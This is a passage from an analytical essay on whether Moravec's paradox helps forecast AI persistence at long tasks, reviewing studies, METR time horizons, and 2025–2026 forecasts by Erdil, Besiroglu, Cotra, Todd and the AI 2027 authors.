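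Comparisons within a fixed set of tasks are more informative. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard arithmetic, mazes, Minesweeper, sudoku and a chess-rook puzzle were for people and for models. The average correlation with human difficulty was 0.59 for a GPT model, 0.62 for a Gemini model and 0.72 for a Claude model. Correlations between the models were no higher, at 0.60 to 0.72. Some results for individual puzzles are very uncertain. For sudoku, the correlation between people and the GPT model could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.58. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's software tasks, too, are generally harder for models if they take people longer, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty stays flat.

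Within one kind of work, then, mostly the same tasks are hard for people and machines. If the paradox holds, it holds across different kinds of work, such as solving a sudoku and tying a shoelace. Persistence is therefore an awkward example of the paradox, because long software projects are hard for people too.

Job tasks would be a less arbitrary sample, since employers have already decided they are worth paying for. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) applied Erdil's version of the paradox to about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Language models scored each task from 0 to 2 on four questions: how much trained workers differ at it, how much digital data exists, how little experience it needs, and how small the human brain's advantage is. Management, science and engineering scored as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and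 construction as the hardest.

These results match Erdil's predictions but hardly test them, because the instructions explained the theory to the models and gave examples, including plumbing as a task where the brain has a large advantage. Schaal acknowledges that such examples may have influenced the scores. The index doesn't record whether anyone has automated a task, though researchers could compare the 2025 scores with later automation. None of the four questions is about how long a task takes, so even if the scores predicted automation well, they would provide little evidence about persistence.

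### Doubts about evolution

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, and says AI researchers have a history of inventing claims about the brain. Moravec accepted that human reasoning rests on much older abilities. Narayanan suspects that a machine can't learn to reason without that foundation.

Language models are evidence against the idea that reasoning needs a foundation in physical experience, since they learned to reason without a body or an animal's experience of the world. But they learned from text written by people who had both, and may have picked up part of that foundation from it. So their success doesn't settle whether reasoning depends on that foundation.

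Narayanan argues that the paradox has done practical harm by encouraging both alarm and false comfort. People who think reasoning is easy for machines see AI win at chess and expect it to run companies or governments soon, while those who think robotics is hard assume they will have plenty of warning before robots take jobs.

The paradox can give forecasters false comfort. Computer vision was a standard example of it until it suddenly improved in 2012. A difficulty can last for decades and then disappear in a few years, so how long it has lasted is poor evidence of how much warning we'll get before it disappears.

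### Open-ended reasoning in 2026

Narayanan argued that reasoning isn't easy for machines by distinguishing closed domains such as chess from open-ended ones such as law and scientific research. He wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended domains was "still very much unsolved".

Nine months later this was no longer a good description of mathematics. Todd (2026) reviews the change in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The best models' scores on FrontierMath rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. That month OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Each Millennium Prize problem carries a prize of a million dollars. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important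 open problems.

Mathematics resembles chess in that the rules for a valid proof are fixed, but a mathematician also has to find a promising approach among unlimited possibilities, and a list of legal moves does not help with that. AI has now solved mathematical problems that had defeated human experts for generations. Superhuman AI reasoning is therefore a fact in mathematics, although Narayanan said that much of his writing rests on the idea that it is a myth.

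He had also suggested a better explanation, that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, or reliable ways to check an answer. Models can't write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good, as they can with chess moves. The mathematics results fit this explanation well, as does METR's finding that models were weaker at designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as another example of work where success is slow to confirm.

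A narrower version of Narayanan's claim therefore still holds. By late 2026, AI had not replaced experts in work that nobody could check quickly, though it was getting better at some of that work.

Erdil and Besiroglu had made a similar distinction in their 2025 interview with Patel. Besiroglu thought that models were good at problems that could be separated neatly from their context, but poor at inventing new conceptual schemes. Erdil said he had never seen a model come up with a mathematical concept that mathematicians found even slightly interesting. Solving a famous problem doesn't fully answer this, because a proof may combine existing concepts in a new way, but it does show that the distinction was less important than it seemed. Todd had also expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and new discoveries, which was one reason he gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving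 a famous problem by December 2027.

### The paradox as a weak signal

The paradox can be defended without claiming that tasks that are hard for humans are easy for machines, and vice versa. Erdil rejected the view that human and machine difficulty are unrelated. He thinks brains and artificial networks work on similar principles, so similar tasks should be hard for both, except where natural selection has given the brain a special advantage. In his view, comparisons with the brain are most useful for tasks that AI can't do at all. Such tasks have no trend to extrapolate, so even a poor clue may be the best available.

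The paradox also corrects a fallacy that *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) says has influenced AI since the field began: "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard." One of the paper's examples is AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 rule that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. The rule works for naming an object in a photograph, but it doesn't account for how much unconscious work the brain can do in a second.

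Forecasters could have made a related mistake about the adding task from 2025. Judging the whole task by one easy step, they would not have expected the best model to make an error within 15 turns in most of its runs. The paradox is a good reason here to distrust the feeling that something is easy, but it doesn't help predict how long the difficulty will last. Reasoning models were doing hundreds of steps within the year.

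The closest thing to a fair test of the paradox is a prediction made in advance, such as Erdil's December 2024 list of work that AI would automate early or late. Two years later, AI had advanced the most in mathematics and programming, both on the early list, and robots still struggled with light bulbs. But models were already good at programming in 2024, and a forecast based only on the amount of training data would have produced much the same list. Running a large company would be a better test, because the skill is recent in evolutionary terms but poorly recorded in training data.

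### Four ways to read the record

Forecasters who want to apply the paradox to persistence can reasonably read the record in four ways.

If the paradox means that evolutionarily old skills stay hard for AI, then the parts of persistence that people share with animals, such as noticing that an approach isn't working and trying another, should improve slowly. Agents should also need far more practice than people do, and what they learn in one kind of work should transfer poorly to others. The fast progress of software agents counts against slow improvement everywhere, but poor transfer is still possible.

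*AI learns recently evolved skills quickly.* Remembering an instruction for weeks and breaking it into steps depends on language, so agents should learn to do it quickly. This view and the view that old skills stay hard come from the same evolutionary argument. They make opposite forecasts for persistence only because Patel and Erdil never settled whether agency is old.

One view is that machines learn a difficult skill once they have the computing power, data and training signal (a way of scoring attempts) it requires. A forecaster who takes this view would ignore how long ago a skill evolved. They would expect persistence to come first in work that software can check or simulate, and later in work where feedback is slow, such as running a company for ten years.

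Narayanan thinks the paradox predicts nothing, which leaves persistence to be judged from current measurements. He doesn't recommend extrapolating from those either. He would rather people prepare for technologies that already exist, since these usually take many years to spread.

The histories of the older difficulties fit the third reading best:

| Difficulty | Years open | What ended it | Does persistence have the same conditions? |
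|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | About 50 | Labeled photographs, graphics cards and a suitable network design | Yes, where software can score the work |
| Walking on two legs | About 50 | Practice in simulation and better hardware | Yes, where practice tasks closely resemble real ones |
| Driving in mapped cities | About 35 | Better software, long testing and human help on call | Partly. Companies can test agents at work, and most mistakes cost less than a crash |
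| Everyday common sense in pronoun puzzles | About 35, counting from the Cyc project | Training on huge amounts of text | Only partly, because little text records how people carry out long work |
| Handling objects with fingers | 65 and counting | Still open, for lack of sturdy hands and data on touch | Software agents need no hands, but records of long work are also scarce |

Five cases are too few to support a probability, and they weren't chosen at random. They are famous because they were hard for machines and easy for people, which is the selection Narayanan objects to. We know how four of them turned out, and we identify the missing conditions by looking back at what worked. The cases also aren't independent, since cheaper computing helped with all of them.

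The number of years a problem has been open is misleading too. For most of the fifty years before 2012, researchers lacked the photographs and computers that object recognition turned out to need. The time from a promising system to a reliable one is more relevant, and it was about four years for object recognition and 25 for driving. If developers first had suitable training for persistence in about 2025, those two cases would put reliable persistence anywhere between 2029 and 2050. That range is too wide to be much use, and the starting date is debatable.

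The third reading also risks explaining anything, because its supporters can always say that some condition is missing when a difficulty remains. To avoid this, they need to name the conditions beforehand. If developers gave agents several years of realistic, well-scored practice at a long office job and the agents still repeated steps without making progress, that would count against the third reading and in favor of the view that old skills stay hard. If agents trained mostly on code became persistent in unfamiliar work without further practice, that would count against the evolutionary argument. Rising scores on freelance projects are some evidence of this, though nobody outside the companies knows how much similar work the models had practiced.

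### Dates near 2045

In April 2025, Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu when AI would be able to replace a remote worker completely. Erdil said around 2045 for everything people can do remotely. Besiroglu suggested a date about five years earlier.

Besiroglu argued mostly by counting the large abilities AI had gained. In the previous ten years there had been perhaps three: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning. That was about one every three years, or one for each thousandfold increase in training computation. He named several that might still be missing, including coherence over long periods, agency, and a full understanding of images and sound.

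Three more abilities at one every three years would take until 2034. But Besiroglu thought training compute could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before it took up a sizable share of the world's output. By his count, that would be enough for one more ability. The other two would depend on slower growth in computing, which helps explain why the dates were so late.

Progress in persistence since then doesn't fit this count well. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the longest horizon METR measured grew about twelvefold. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that no leading company had carried out a training run in that time substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. They stress that this is very uncertain, because companies reveal little about training. If they are right, agents became much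 more persistent at software work without anything like a thousandfold increase in training computation, though coherence in other kinds of work may need far more.

Patel also asked his guests what would persuade them that they were wrong and that the last missing ability had arrived. Besiroglu said one sign would be an AI that could download any new game from Steam, an online store for computer games, and play it to the end, if the game was too new for the model to have read about it. Another would be revenue of about $500 billion for OpenAI. He didn't think $100 billion would mean much, and gave it perhaps a 40 percent chance. Erdil added that people pay trillions of dollars for oil, so high revenue doesn't prove that a product will transform the economy.

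The game is a good test of persistence because it removes the knowledge that models usually rely on. Claude's success at Pokémon doesn't qualify, since the internet is full of advice about Pokémon. As for revenue, Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is much more than most forecasters expected, but even the two companies' combined revenue is only a fifth of Besiroglu's figure.

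Erdil's smaller prediction, that agents would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, did better. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an announcement that, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo, showed it booking a trip on Expedia. The ability had arrived about when Erdil expected, though a company's demonstration is weak evidence of reliability.

Erdil has since moved his dates earlier. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that by late November his median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil also expected that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, and to beat any game on Steam. In 2025 he had said that AI was still very far from handling a generic Steam game.

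The time remaining on Erdil's forecast fell from 20 years to 14, and a year and a half of that six-year drop was just time passing. If "full automation" now includes physical work, he has changed his mind by more than the dates suggest. A forecaster can expect one of Besiroglu's signs within about a year and still forecast 2040, because the forecast should already allow for that sign. Its arrival in 2027 should move Erdil's date only a little, but if it doesn't arrive, his date should move later.

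Erdil is also less certain than a single date implies. Patel reports that Erdil saw around a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, put the chance above 50 percent.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Cotra based the forecast for 2026 on the trend in measured time horizons, not on evolution. On January 14, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours (5 × 2 × 2) by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and put a 60 percent chance on a result between about 15 and 40 hours.

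In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so one doubling in the next ten months would reach Cotra's forecast. The estimate was rough, but the results behind it were strong. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. On March 5, seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra raised it to more than 100 hours.

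At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November, 12 hours in February would become about 82 hours in December:

12 × 2^(10 / 3.6) ≈ 82

The revised forecast assumed slightly faster growth than METR later found. That forecast may be impossible to score, since METR had trouble measuring anything above 16 hours with its earlier tasks.

Cotra also questioned whether horizons would still mean much at that length. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that would take one person years almost always consists of smaller ones. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces.

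If long projects could be divided among agents, the difficulty of persistence would have an upper limit, since no single agent would have to keep going for a year. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. The formal proofs of September and October 2026 show how far such division can go when a checker verifies every boundary between the pieces.

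In January, Cotra had also made ten forecasts about what AI could do by the end of the year, in game play, logistics, video, game design and mathematics. In each category, Cotra gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing an easier task and about a 20 percent chance of managing a harder one. If those chances were right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Cotra (2026) scored the forecasts in August, in *Hurtling through 2026*, after deciding that AI had already disproved a prediction that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though a closer look showed that the result was more ambiguous.

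### Todd's scoring

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

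| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, superforecasters | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
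| Share of work tasks done with AI help, most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts, on time horizons, revenue and AI help at work, were within his stated range or on course to be. The two clear misses were on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. We would expect this pattern if a good training signal is what allows AI to overcome a difficulty, but five forecasts by one person can't establish that.

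Todd and Cotra made the same mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, and neither knew whether the faster trend would last, so they guessed somewhere between it and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued. Compromising was still reasonable at the time, and forecasters who instead assume a recent speedup will last will be wrong whenever progress returns to its earlier pace.

"Almost everyone" also leaves out some forecasts that overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario, AI 2027, with events and found that measured progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5 percent. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88 percent by the end of that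 year, and the result was 81 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario.

### Benchmarks and jobs

Most of these forecasts were about benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, and would come true once a model reached a certain score. Forecasts about jobs require more, because an employer can do without a person only when the model can also do the parts of the job that the benchmark doesn't test.

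In his 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said that hardly anyone is paid only to book flights, and that even travel agents spend most of their time on other things. Patel replied that everything people do on a computer consists of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil answered that this is like saying everything people do consists of moving parts of their bodies. Each movement is simple, but combining them is hard. The experiments on persistence examined the same distinction between a step and a long task.

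A forecast of AI's time horizon can change a lot while a forecast of full automation stays the same. Between January and March, Cotra raised the time horizon she expected AI to reach by the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100. But she kept her estimate at 10 percent for the chance that AI would by then do all AI research and development without people. On Planned Obsolescence, she explained that this work also needs research judgment and creativity, and that AI still seemed worse than people at both. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

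Nobody knows how to convert one kind of forecast into the other. Naam's comparison suggests that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task agents can handle at OpenAI and Google, even after allowing for impossible requests. The wider economy had changed even less. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by late 2026. Narayanan would expect this even if the models were fully capable, because companies need years to reorganize around a new technology. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam power with electricity.

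In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an "automated coder", which they define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had been using METR's time horizons, but didn't know how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

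Lifland and colleagues now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly the gain in speed doubles and extend that trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. One doubling would make them twice as fast, and two would make them three times as fast.

The speedup is closer to what employers care about than a time horizon is, but it's harder to measure. In their February review, Lifland and Kokotajlo had to lower their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so their figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original figure for the spring, when the scenario starts.
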